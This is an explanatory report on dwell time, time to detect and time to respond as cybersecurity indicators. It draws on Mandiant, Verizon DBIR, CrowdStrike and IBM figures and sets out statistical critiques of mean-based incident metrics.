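# Dwell time, time to detect and time to respond as security indicators

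## What dwell time, time to detect and time to respond measure

Dwell time, time to detect and time to respond measure how quickly an organisation notices a break-in to its computer systems and stops it. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spent inside before anyone found out. Time to detect runs from the start of an attack, or of one step in it, to when the defender first recognises it. Time to respond runs from detection to a later point, such as when the defender has cut the intruder off. Security companies publish dwell times every year, and many security teams track their own figures and report them to management.

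Companies often use these figures as key risk indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that management watches for signs that a risk is rising. For example, a firm might decide that its board must hear about any quarter in which the typical intrusion took more than a day to contain. For a company that develops AI, one of the gravest risks is the theft of model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card number, so the thief can keep running the model on any suitable hardware and copy the file as often as he likes.

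### The clocks, worked on one intrusion

In a hypothetical intrusion at a software company, an attacker buys an employee's password and uses it to log in to that employee's laptop.

| Event | Date and time |
|---|---|
| First access (the laptop) | 2 March, 09:00 |
| Second machine (a file server) | 2 March, 15:00 |
| Copying of data out of the company begins | 12 March, 09:00 |
| The attacker returns for more files | 22 March, 08:50 |
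| Security software raises an alert | 22 March, 09:00 |
| An analyst opens the alert | 22 March, 09:40 |
| Containment: the company cuts off the attacker's access | 24 March, 09:00 |
| Removal: staff delete the last of the attacker's tools | 1 April, 09:00 |

Every measure is a subtraction between two of these rows.

| Measure | Start | Stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | First access | Second machine | 6 hours |
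| Time to exfiltration (copying data out) | First access | Copying begins | 10 days |
| Dwell time | First access | Alert | 20 days |
| Time to detect the attack | First access | Alert | 20 days |
| Time to detect the copying | Copying begins | Alert | 10 days |
| Time to detect the return visit | Attacker returns | Alert | 10 minutes |
| Time to respond (acknowledged) | Alert | Analyst opens it | 40 minutes |
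| Time to respond (contained) | Alert | Containment | 2 days |
| Time to respond (removed) | Alert | Removal | 10 days |
| Whole stay | First access | Removal | 30 days |

Ten minutes and twenty days are both correct times to detect for this case. The software reacted to the attacker's return on 22 March, so a team that counts from the event that triggered the alert will record ten minutes. After a full investigation, the same team could record twenty days. Readers need the starting point to know which interval a figure measures.

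This example treats the alert as the moment of detection. A stricter team would use the moment a person understood the alert, which adds 40 minutes in this case and could add days at a company whose analysts have a backlog.

### Where the clocks stop

Time to respond is defined even more loosely, because a response has no natural end. The abbreviation MTTR, common in reports to management, doesn't show which end point was chosen or even what the R stands for. In an appendix to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), an annual statistical study of breaches, officers of the US Secret Service expand it as "Mean Time to Respond/Repair". Two companies that performed identically may report 40 minutes and ten days because they chose different end points.

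Formats for recording incidents differ in the same way. An older version of STIX, a standard for exchanging data about attacks, has separate fields for when the victim discovered the incident, opened it as a case, contained it and restored its systems. A white paper on incident data from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has a timeline of only two dates, detection and "effective control". Verizon's scheme is VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Its documentation page *Response* combines containment and restoration into a single milestone and counts the time to it from the initial compromise. That gives 22 days for the software company, if it records containment. VERIS's data format counts containment from discovery, which gives two days.

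Dwell time has a more settled meaning, mainly because one firm supplies the best-known figures. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins for victims, reports on its investigations every year, most recently in the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Google Cloud defines dwell time as the period an attacker is on a system "from compromise to detection". Detection includes being told of the breach by someone else. The 2016 edition of *M-Trends*, as quoted in Bruneau's *A Look at the Mandiant M-Trends 2016 Report* (2016), measured dwell time until the victim discovered the breach "or was notified" of it.

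Even Mandiant was not always clear about when to stop counting. In an early edition of *M-Trends*, on the investigations of 2011, a caption on the page of headline numbers refers to days "before detection", but a question on the same page is about the time from the earliest evidence of compromise to Mandiant's involvement. If the software company had called Mandiant on 25 March, the count would be 20 days by the caption's definition and 23 by the question's.

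Some security teams count dwell time until they remove the intruder, reasoning that an intruder they have detected but not yet expelled is still inside. By that definition, the invented case has a dwell time of 30 days. This report follows Mandiant and counts dwell time only until detection.

Breach-notification laws have produced another measure, the time from a breach to its notification, which outsiders sometimes mistake for time to detect. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found this delay lengthening in breach reports that companies had to file with the attorneys general of eight US states. Slow detection, investigation or paperwork would each lengthen it, and the two dates alone do not separate these causes.

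### How investigators date the first compromise

The start date in the invented case is certain because it was made up. In a real case, investigators start at the alert and work backwards. They examine the machine that triggered the alert, identify the account or tool the attacker used there, and search the other machines for the same account or tool. They repeat this until they find no older trace, and count the oldest one as day one.

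Investigators look for more than malware when they date an intrusion. Mandiant reported that only 54% of the compromised machines in the 2011 investigations contained any malware, and that the attackers had also used valid credentials in every case. For the remaining machines, the investigators relied on event logs, the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings), lists of scheduled tasks, captured network traffic and fragments of deleted files. At one technology company with 30,000 machines, they found 63 compromised, of which 12 held malware. They identified the other 51 from traces that included registry entries left by remote desktop sessions on 12 machines and old malware preserved in a restore point (a saved snapshot of the system) on ten. If the first machine compromised was one of the 51, an investigator who looked only for malware would have dated the start of the intrusion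 too late.

Attackers also tamper with the evidence. Mandiant's early edition describes "timestomping", in which intruders change the dates on their files to match the legitimate files around them. An investigator who trusted such a date could place the break-in years too early. Wiping logs removes the oldest traces and makes the stay look shorter. Mandiant writes of the 2025 intrusions that such techniques make it nearly impossible to reconstruct the timeline of data theft.

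Evidence of when an intrusion began is often lost without any tampering, because victims delete old logs to save storage. A standard retention period is 90 days. In the invented case this makes no difference, because the alert came on day 20. If it had come on 30 July, day 150, the logs would have gone back only to 1 May. They would have shown the attacker already active that day, and unless some other trace had survived, investigators could have said only that the dwell time was "at least 90 days". If "at least" were then left out of a table, the table would list a dwell time of 90 days for an intrusion that lasted 150.

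In the article *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who heads Mandiant's consulting business, describes intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden means of re-entry) that attackers install on network appliances. Dwell times in these intrusions approach 400 days, so victims with 90-day logs cannot see how the attacker got in or how far the intrusion reached. Mandiant could still compute an average dwell time, which means that some evidence of the start date must have outlasted the logs in at least some cases. Such evidence is scarce on edge devices, the firewalls, VPN gateways and routers at the border of a network. These devices usually cannot run detection software, and Kutscher adds that their small storage leaves investigators few artifacts to work with.

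Careful investigators therefore state a start date as a bound. Lee, in *M-Trends*, quotes an early Mandiant case in which more than 150 systems appeared to have been compromised, and the earliest known compromise had occurred "at least two years prior". The "at least" tends to be lost when such cases are included in a statistic. The start date is known in exercises by a red team, testers who attack an organisation with its permission, because they record when they started.

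### Who finds the intrusion

Dwell time ends at detection, regardless of who detects the intrusion, so it should be reported with the detection source. Mandiant distinguishes internal detection by the victim, notification by an external party such as the police or a security firm, and notification by the attacker, usually through a ransom note. In its 2025 investigations, victims first found evidence of the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. External parties notified them in 34% of cases, and attackers did so in 14%. In 2011, victims detected only 6% of intrusions themselves, and external parties notified them of the other 94%.

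Ransomware intrusions, in which malicious software locks a victim's data and the attacker demands payment, are discovered differently. Of the 2025 cases, the attacker announced 44%, the victim found 41% first, and an external party reported 15%.

A ransom note shortens dwell time by revealing the intrusion, even if the organisation's defences detected nothing. If the software company's attacker had locked its files on 12 March and demanded money, the dwell time would have been ten days, half the figure in the table, even though the company's detection would have been worse. Separating cases by who detected the intrusion partly solves this problem. Organisations that detected intrusions internally in 2025 did so in about nine days, compared with a median of 14 days for all cases, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

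### Median, mean and percentile

Ten invented dwell times, in days and in order, are enough to show what the summary figures do:

1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 13, 20, 45, 120, 400

The median is the middle value. With ten cases, it is halfway between the two middle values, 9 and 13, which gives 11 days. The mean is the sum divided by the number of cases, 620 divided by 10, or 62 days. Eight of the ten intrusions were shorter than the mean. The single 400-day case raises the mean because it makes up almost two thirds of the sum.

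The median is the 50th percentile. The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the cases do not exceed, which here is the ninth value, 120 days. With so few cases the choice of formula matters, and some spreadsheet formulas interpolate between the ninth and tenth values and give 148 days.

If the longest intrusion lasts 800 days instead of 400, the mean rises from 62 to 102, but the median stays at 11 and the 90th percentile at 120. Statisticians call the small share of very long cases the tail, and its length does not affect the median. The median is therefore a stable measure of the ordinary case but a poor measure of the worst. The mean includes every day of the tail, so one or two cases can change it sharply from year to year.

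Mandiant's headline figure is a median, while MTTD and MTTR, the abbreviations security teams use for detection and response, refer to means, so the two are not directly comparable. The 2025 median of 14 days means that about half of the intrusions lasted no longer than that, but it doesn't show how long the rest lasted. Verizon's analysts prefer to plot the whole spread of cases as dots, which they say gives considerably more information than an average or a median (*2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, 2026).

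### Who gets into the samples

M-Trends and the DBIR are the two main public sources for these figures, and they collect their cases in different ways. The 2026 edition of M-Trends covers the work of Mandiant's consultants in 2025, when they spent over 500,000 hours investigating what the firm calls targeted attack activity. Because Mandiant investigated the cases itself, it dated them all by one method.

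A case enters Mandiant's data only if a break-in succeeds, somebody notices it, and the victim brings in Mandiant. The data therefore leave out firms that clean up by themselves or hire a competitor. The mix of victims and attackers also changes from year to year, which can shift the median. Kutscher reports that high-tech companies made up 17% of targets in 2025, replacing finance (14.6%) as the most targeted sector. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%.

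The DBIR's dataset is much larger and less uniform. Verizon, the telecommunications company, gathers records from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response and forensics firms, police forces and cyber insurers. The 2026 edition draws on more than 31,000 security incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, of which more than 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. It defines a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party has demonstrably obtained data, which happened on 12 March in the invented intrusion.

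VERIS makes the contributions comparable. Verizon's analysts and some contributors enter cases in the scheme directly, and the analysts convert the other contributors' records. Each record covers who acted, by what method, on which asset and with what effect, and can include a timeline. To pass the quality filter, a record normally needs at least seven details across 34 fields, including at least one known type of attack. Flooding attacks that only knock a service offline need fewer details, and Verizon makes exceptions for some confirmed breaches. Verizon excludes attacks on private individuals that have no link to an organisation.

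A random sample of organisations would require choosing companies at random and searching each for intruders, whether or not it suspected any. Neither source does this. In its methodology appendix, Verizon calls its data a "sample of convenience" and makes no claim that the findings represent all breaches. It expects publicly disclosed breaches to be over-represented and classified ones to be under-represented, and ransomware may be over-represented in years with many cases. The margin of error of 0.9 percentage points that Verizon gives for breaches accounts only for chance variation in sampling. More records of the same kind would shrink that margin but would not correct these distortions.

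In another appendix to the DBIR, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue explains that the 48% of breaches involving ransomware is a share among organisations that suffered a breach, detected it, and reported it or had somebody report it for them, so it is not a company's chance of being hit. Every dwell time figure is limited in the same way. The 14-day median, for example, covers only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. Estimating the figure for all intrusions would require what Avanzi and colleagues call the reporting propensity, the ratio of breaches reported in a period to breaches that occurred. They argue that this ratio is reasonably constant for reports under a stable state law, but nobody knows it for M-Trends or the DBIR.

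Time figures from a database like Verizon's also leave out some cases. Verizon treats an unknown value as unmeasured and excludes the record from the count for that item. A victim whose logs go back only 90 days may have no date for the first compromise. If the contributor enters "unknown", the case still counts as a breach but is excluded from any statistic on how long discovery took. Cases that took a long time to discover are the most likely to be excluded this way.

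## The case for detection and response times as indicators

An intruder who has just logged in to a laptop still needs time to find the data he wants, gain permission to read it and copy it out. If the defender cuts him off before he finishes, the company has little to pay for beyond cleaning some machines. Detection and response times show how quickly a defender can cut an intruder off.

### Time-based security

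Winn Schwartau, the author of *Information Warfare*, turned this idea into a formula in the late 1990s. After Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, presented it to practitioners and security vendors, he restated it for general readers. A system is secure, he argued, if

P > D + R

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) defines the terms precisely. Protection time, P, is how long the attacker needs to succeed. Detection time, D, is the time to detect the attack. Reaction time, R, is the time to respond, which ends when the defender has restored a safe state.

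Suppose the clock starts when the attack begins. The attacker finishes at time P, and the defender stops him at time D + R. The defender's margin is therefore

M = P − D − R

and the defence holds if M is positive.

In the invented intrusion at the software company, the attacker began copying files after ten days, the alert came after 20, and containment took two more. If we count the start of copying as the attacker's success, P is 10, D is 20 and R is 2, so M is minus 12 days. A faster response alone could not have prevented the copying, because the alert came ten days after it began. The company could have prevented it by detecting the intruder within eight days, or by putting enough obstacles in his way to delay the copying past day 22. If an alert on the file server had caught him on day 5, containment on day 7 would have come three days before the copying was due to begin.

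Because the margin is protection time (P) minus detection time (D) and response time (R), cutting a second from detection or response widens it as much as adding a second of protection. A manager can therefore compare options by price. If a night shift of analysts would shorten detection by a day and stricter access controls would delay an intruder by a day, the company should buy whichever is cheaper. This equivalence is exact only if the terms are independent, and they often aren't. A barrier that forces an intruder to try many passwords also creates more activity for software to detect, so it can lengthen P and shorten D.

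Fast detection is also of little use if nobody can respond. Farhang and Grossklags give the example of a hijacking in February 2014, when the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight seized the plane and told ground control he had done so. The hijacking was easy to detect, but the Swiss Air Force sent no escort because the plane landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. and the air force did not fly before 8 a.m.

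The formula is hard to apply to a computer network because nobody knows P. A vault maker can time how long a cutting torch takes to get through the door, but a company can't be sure how long its defences would delay an attacker who knows of a flaw that it doesn't. Schwartau therefore sets P to zero, as for a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window, which leaves the exposure, E = D + R. If the shop's alarm goes off in one second and the robbers allow two minutes for the police to arrive, E is 121 seconds, and the owner has to ask how much a gang can steal in that time.

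Schwartau's network example works the same way. Detection software notices an attack in ten seconds, a message reaches the person on duty in two minutes, that person takes five minutes to get to a keyboard, and the fix takes two minutes, for a total exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He adds that notification can take as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. A company with that delay would cut its exposure by nine seconds if it made its detection software ten times faster, and by nearly 64 hours if it hired weekend staff.

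This version makes the strongest case for D and R as indicators. A company that can't measure its protection can still measure its exposure, and a shorter exposure is always better, provided that the attack is detected at all. Schwartau (2000), writing in Times Higher Education, concluded that faster detection and reaction allow a company to rely less on protection it cannot measure.

Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real values of the three terms in a public database of breaches recorded in Verizon's VERIS format. Only 150 of the 1,795 hacking and malware incidents had an exact discovery time. These took an average of 198 days to discover, and victims discovered only about a third of them within 60 days. The sample is small and covers only publicly disclosed breaches, but it suggests that many companies could save the most time in detection.

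### The 1-10-60 target and breakout time

The only natural target for exposure is zero. CrowdStrike, which sells intrusion-detection software, based its target on its measurements of breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. According to CrowdStrike's Scott Taschler, the first machine is almost never the one the intruder needs, so the intruder has to move before reaching anything valuable. A defender who removes the intruder before that move has only one compromised machine to deal with.

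The average breakout time in intrusions in 2017 was 1 hour and 58 minutes. In response, CrowdStrike set a target called the 1-10-60 rule, which its *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) gives as one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and an hour to remediate it. The three steps take 71 minutes if they run one after another, or 60 if the hour covers everything. Either way, a defender who met the target would have finished at least 47 minutes before the average breakout time in 2017.

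Attackers have not kept to that pace. The averages below come directly from CrowdStrike, except the 2024 figure, which comes from a vendor's summary, Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*.

| Year of intrusions | Attackers counted | Average breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | All | 1 h 58 min |
| 2018 | All | about 4 h 30 min |
| 2019 | All | 9 h |
| 2021, to August | All | 2 h 30 min |
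| 2021, to August | Criminals only | about 1 h 30 min |
| 2024 | Criminals only | 48 min |
| 2025 | Criminals only | 29 min |

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds, and that in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of entry. A defender who takes the full time allowed by the 1-10-60 target finishes at least half an hour after the average breakout, which takes 29 minutes. The inequality still holds as a principle, but the 1-10-60 target no longer satisfies it. CrowdStrike conceded as early as 2019 that the target could be too slow, because Russian state groups already averaged under 19 minutes.

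Intrusions run by AI agents leave defenders even less time. In an interview reported in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), Adam Meyers, CrowdStrike's head of intelligence, described an agent working for a group that CrowdStrike calls VAULT PANDA. The agent ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds. If the defender's hour had started with the first command, all 1,100 would have run before it ended.

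Average breakout times need the same care as dwell times. In *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021), CrowdStrike attributes the rise in the average between 2017 and 2019 largely to an influx of less skilled criminals, so the average rose without any known attacker slowing down. The company also notes that intruders move faster through badly defended networks. The averages leave out intruders who are stopped on the first machine, because they never break out. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in these figures, since it sells products that promise to help defenders respond before breakout.

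Few companies have come near the target. MSSP Alert's *Organizations Need to Address “Breakout Time” CrowdStrike Report Says* reports that organisations in CrowdStrike's 2019 survey needed 162 hours on average to detect, triage, investigate and contain an incident. Containment alone took 31 hours after detection.

### What dwell time adds

CrowdStrike's writers prefer to time each step because they think dwell time shows that a company was slow to find an intruder but not what to fix. Mandiant uses dwell time to judge whether organisations in general are getting better at detecting attacks, as its analysts did in RSA Conference's *Under a Month! Organizations Are Detecting Threats Faster than Ever Before*. The median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations had fallen from 416 days in its first report to 24 days in the year to September 2020. Over the same period, the share of cases that victims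 detected themselves had risen from 6% to 59%.

The second figure strengthens the first, since the median could also have fallen if attackers had become easier for outsiders to spot while victims noticed no more than before. In the year to September 2020, the median was 12 days for intrusions that victims found themselves and 73 days for those an outside party reported. Mandiant's analysts therefore interpret the falling median as progress, though they acknowledge that ransomware, which tends to be discovered early, has affected it.

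For a single organization, dwell time measures how long an intruder could work undisturbed. CrowdStrike's *Approaching Zero Dwell Time* (2017) cites well-known breaches in which intruders stayed for five months at the retailer Home Depot and for a year each at Sony and the US government's personnel office. They had time to move from machine to machine and copy data. These examples show what attackers can do during a long stay, but they don't include any long stays that did little harm.

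Early detection also lets investigators read the logs from the break-in before the company deletes them. Without those logs, the company may not learn how the intruder got in and may leave the same way open. If it can't tell what the intruder took, it may have to assume that everything within reach was stolen when it notifies customers.

### What slow breaches cost

Executives most often hear the case for speed in financial terms, usually from IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report. The latest edition covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. Ponemon's researchers interview staff at breached organisations and estimate the cost of each activity that followed the breach. Paubox's *Healthcare tops breach costs for 13th consecutive year* lists the categories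 as detection and escalation, notification, post-breach response, and lost business.

The average breach cost $4.99 million. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that organisations took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, with 183 days to identify it and 64 to contain it. The 183 days can't be compared directly with Mandiant's 14, because IBM's figure is a mean from interviews, while Mandiant's is a median from its own investigations of a different set of victims.

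| Time to identify and contain | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Under 200 days | $4.32 million |
| Over 200 days | $5.65 million |

The slower group paid $1.33 million (31%) more. *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (Maxam and Davis, 2024) quotes a similar gap of $1.12 million from an earlier edition. It also cites an analysis in which halving dwell time would cut the cost of an attack by about 30%.

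SecureWorld's article attributes the gap in cost "almost entirely" to how fast the organisation found and closed the breach. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the relationship a correlation, which is all the two averages can show.

Breaches that take longer to contain cost more partly because they are often larger, and size increases both the time and the cost. A company that loses one mailbox can contain the damage in days, but an equally competent company with intruders on 40 servers in three countries will need months and pay far more. IBM's data are consistent with this, since breaches of data stored across multiple locations took the longest to identify and contain, at 256 days.

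Well-run companies may also handle breaches faster and lose less money to them without the speed causing the savings. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), organisations that used AI and automation in their security work saved an average of $1.93 million per breach, and SecureWorld reports that extensive users were also faster. Such companies probably also have more staff, better backups and less unprotected data, any of which could lower the cost of a breach without changing the time to detect it. A cost gap that recurs from one edition to the next is unlikely to be chance, but a lasting difference between well-run and badly run companies would also produce it.

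The comparison also doesn't show how much a given improvement is worth. SecureWorld calls the 200-day mark a "cost cliff", but two averages can't show whether costs jump at that point or rise steadily. They are even less informative about the minutes that the 1-10-60 target concerns, because a breach contained in an hour and one contained in six months fall in the same group.

Speed probably still affects cost. An article on the RSA Conference site uses the example of the retailer Target, which lost 110 million customer records, including credit card numbers, to theft. Had Target stopped the intruder before the download, it would still have had to check and rebuild its systems, but it would have avoided more than $150 million in settlements, legal costs and damage to its brand. In Schwartau's terms, this saving comes from getting D + R below P. A company that is 100 days too late instead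 of 200 may spend less on the investigation, but it has still lost the card numbers.

### Cheap, repeatable and easy to explain

Time to respond takes almost no effort to collect, because security software records when it raised an alert and the team's case system records when somebody opened and closed the case. Time to detect takes more work, since someone has to find out when the attack began, but a company that investigates its incidents properly does this anyway.

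A company can also compare its own figures over time. Its network, staff and definitions differ less between quarters than they do from another firm's, so a rise in time to contain is worth investigating even if nobody knows how the company ranks against its competitors. Schwartau recommended time as a benchmark for this reason. Red team exercises can provide figures for quarters without a real attack, and CrowdStrike suggests using the 1-10-60 target in such exercises.

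Boards understand hours and days without training. They have no obvious way to judge whether blocking 40,000 emails in a month is a good result, but they can see the problem if containment takes two days and intruders spread to other systems within half an hour. Companies can also base the threshold for a key risk indicator on how fast attackers move, while a count of blocked emails has no such outside reference. According to CrowdStrike, some companies write the 1-10-60 target into contracts with the firms that monitor their networks, and some insurers have experimented with it.

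The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, as CrowdStrike quotes it, called a company's ability to detect, investigate and remediate intrusions rapidly "a useful indicator of the maturity of its security operations". It recommended that Congress specify which security records publicly traded companies must keep, including records of how quickly they detect, investigate and remediate intrusions in red-team tests.

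## The case against relying on them

A company that compares its figures from one quarter to the next assumes that they change when its defences get better or worse. Engineers who study outages of online services have tested a similar assumption and found that averages of incident times often change by chance. They object mainly to the averaging, and some propose better ways to measure. A sceptic could also object that intruders whom nobody finds never enter the figures, so no way of calculating the figures could reveal them.

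### When a real improvement doesn't show

Companies that run online services time their outages much as security teams time intrusions, and many report a mean time to recovery (MTTR). In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping such services running), Štěpán Davidovič tested whether MTTR would show an improvement he knew to be real.

According to Courtney Nash (2022), in *Rethinking Reliability*, Davidovič simulated an improvement to real outages, some from Google and others that he collected from companies' public status pages. He divided a company's outages at random into two groups and shortened every outage in one group by 10%, as if the company had bought a tool that always worked. He then subtracted the mean of the shortened group from the mean of the other group. A positive result meant that the MTTR reflected the improvement.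 He repeated the procedure many times by computer with a new random division each time, a method called Monte Carlo simulation.

The table combines Davidovič's results, as quoted in *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* by the software vendor Blameless, with the outage counts in Nash's *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (2022).

| Company | Outages in 2019 | Simulations in which the MTTR got worse | Simulations in which the MTTR improved by at least 15 minutes |
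|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

At companies A and B, the MTTR was only slightly better than a coin toss at showing whether the tool had worked. Company C, which had the most outages, did better, but its MTTR still gave the wrong result in one simulation out of five. Davidovič also compared groups of outages without shortening any, and many of those simulations still showed a much shorter or longer MTTR.

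Most outages are short and a few are very long. When outages are randomly divided into two groups, a single very long one can raise its group's mean by more than the 10% cut lowers it. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) simulated a year with 25 outages a month, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 15 minutes. The monthly MTTR stayed below five minutes for two months, jumped to about 12 in the third, fell steadily until the eighth, and shot up in the twelfth. A manager would have seen a setback, a recovery and a crisis, although the distribution stayed the same all year.

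His artificial data follow a power law, in which extreme values are so common that even a very large sample gives a poor estimate of the mean. Davidovič thought that real durations looked lognormal, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. A lognormal distribution also has a long tail, but extreme values are less common, so collecting more incidents improves the estimate.

### What the VOID found

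Nash leads the VOID, the Verica Open Incident Database, which collects public reports of software failures. It held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations in March 2022 and almost 10,000 later that year. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, 53% of the incidents in the VOID's 2021 report appeared to outsiders to end within two hours, and the durations of the rest formed a long tail.

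Nash's team repeated Davidovič's experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the simulations, the MTTR got longer even though half the incidents had become shorter. The security magazine CSO reports that the VOID concluded a 10% cut didn't reliably lower the MTTR at any sample size. Nash gives a milder account in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, where she writes that one company with thousands of incidents came closer to a clear result, though its figure was still sometimes wrong. She adds that no company wants thousands of incidents in order to get a better average.

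Across about 7,000 incidents, the VOID also found no link between how long an incident lasted and how severe the company had rated it, apart from tiny effects at two companies. One of the longest incidents in Nash's talk, at the video company Wistia, lasted 116 hours, but it was an update to some logs that didn't much worry anyone.

Davidovič offers better ways to measure in some contexts, but these findings led Nash to go further and recommend that companies drop the MTTR and study incidents one at a time. If managers insist on numbers, she suggests counting the people and teams involved in each incident, the staff who read the write-ups, and the near misses. She concedes that defining a near miss may be as hard as defining the MTTR.

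### Whether intrusions behave like outages

Davidovič and the VOID studied outages, not break-ins. Dark Reading's *Why Mean Time to Repair Is Not Always A Useful Security Metric* applies Nash's criticism to security teams and quotes her warning that mean time to repair could cause false confidence or needless concern, but the criticism is still based on the outage data.

The argument depends on two features, skew and small numbers, and intrusions have both. *The Blue Team Myth* (2015), a post on Windows IR, a blog about investigating break-ins, quotes figures from Mandiant's report of that year. The median stay was 205 days and the longest was 2,982 days, over 14 times the median. Losses from breaches also appear to be skewed. *Measuring Incident Duration*, by the blogger jabenninghoff, who has worked with security incident data, reports that the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm,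 found that these losses closely follow a lognormal distribution.

Serious intrusions are also much rarer than outages. The same article cites Cyentia's estimate that an organisation suffers a large public security incident about once every three to ten years, depending on its size. A company with one such case in five years has too little data for a meaningful average.

Other differences between outages and intrusions mostly make these indicators even less reliable for security. Customers usually notice when a service goes down, but intruders try to stay hidden and may destroy the evidence of when they got in. Intruders also influence how long an intrusion lasts, so a company's average can change because a different sort of criminal has started targeting it.

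Unlike the other measures, the typical time to acknowledge an alert can be fairly stable, because a security team may open thousands of alerts a month. But most alerts aren't intrusions, so the figure mainly shows whether the team has enough staff for its queue.

The VOID's finding on severity applies less well to intrusions. A long outage that affects only a log file does little harm, but an intruder with more time can reach more machines. The breaches in IBM's data that took longer to identify and contain also cost more on average, though the extra time may not be the cause.

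### Ten intrusions a year

The ten invented dwell times used earlier to compare the mean with the median (1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 13, 20, 45, 120 and 400 days) can also show how chance affects a security team's figures. Suppose a company's defences never change and it suffers ten intrusions every year, each equally likely to have any of these dwell times.

Each intrusion has a 10% chance of being a 400-day case, so a year with ten intrusions has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of including none. The mean depends mostly on how many of these cases happen to fall in that year.

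| 400-day intrusions in the year | Share of years | Typical mean dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 24 days |
| One | 39% | 62 days |
| Two or more | 26% | 112 days |

"Typical" here means the average of the mean over all years of that kind. A security chief could easily take the credit for a fall from 62 days to 24, or lose his job over a rise from 62 to 112.

Now suppose the company buys a tool that halves every dwell time, a far bigger improvement than the 10% in Davidovič's experiment. In 23% of cases, the year before the purchase will contain no 400-day intrusion, and the year after will contain at least one that would have lasted 400 days but that the tool cut to 200. In those cases the mean rises, on average, from 24 days to 41, so the tool appears to have lengthened dwell times.

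The median is steadier, but it still varies by chance. The median of these ten values is 11 days, but the company's median will be 20 days or more in about one year out of five, and six days or less in about one year out of six. If the board had set 20 days as the threshold for a key risk indicator, chance alone would trigger an alarm about once every five years.

Analysts sometimes drop the longest cases before averaging, which makes the average more stable but removes the intrusions that matter most. Brooker (2026) makes the same complaint about outages, where trimmed means discard the long tail of recovery times that dominates what customers experience.

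### What the defenders of averages reply

Jabenninghoff agrees that the mean is misleading but thinks it is a mistake to stop measuring incidents. To find out how many incidents a company would need to see an improvement, he generated two groups of lognormal durations modelled on one of Davidovič's companies, with a median of about 70 minutes, and shortened one group by a fixed percentage. He used the geometric mean instead of the ordinary mean. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the durations, so it gives less weight to extremes. He counted an improvement as detected if the difference was significant on a standard test.

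| Incidents in each group | True reduction | Simulations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 76% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 100 | 50% | 98% |

A single company has too few incidents to detect small improvements. At 100 incidents a year, collecting 4,000 before a change and 4,000 after it would take 80 years. A company with many incidents can detect large improvements, because a halving shows up with 100 incidents on each side of the change. But a company with ten intrusions a year would need a decade on each side to detect a halving, and by then its network, staff and attackers would have changed several times. Real intrusion times may also vary more than the simulated outage times, which would raise the number of incidents needed.

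He recommends pooling the data. Eighty organisations with 100 incidents each a year could collect in one year what a single organisation would need 80 years to collect. Cyentia used pooled data to show that, despite the skew, losses from ransomware rose significantly between 2019 and 2023. Pooling answers the objection better for Mandiant's figures than for those of a company's own security team. The long fall in Mandiant's median is far too large to be likely due to chance, but pooling doesn't correct for the changing mix of cases.

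A company can also judge each case against a target without averaging anything. If it aims to contain intruders within an hour and one case takes two days, that case needs investigating, whatever happened in the other nine. Nash would reply that a company can review its incidents without a target. That is true of ten cases a year, but a team with a target at least has to record when each case began and ended.

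The strongest practical objection to the averages may be their effect on the people who produce them. Blameless warns that if bonuses depend on the figure, staff may avoid raising problems that would worsen it, or even misreport it. De Vesine and Luck, engineers at the monitoring company Datadog, say that MTTR creates perverse incentives as well as false insights. In security, the averages can discourage teams from searching old logs, because uncovering a 400-day intrusion is excellent work but worsens the team's average.

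### Attackers who never enter the figures

A sceptic could accept all of these repairs and still deny that the measures reveal anything about the attackers a company should fear most.

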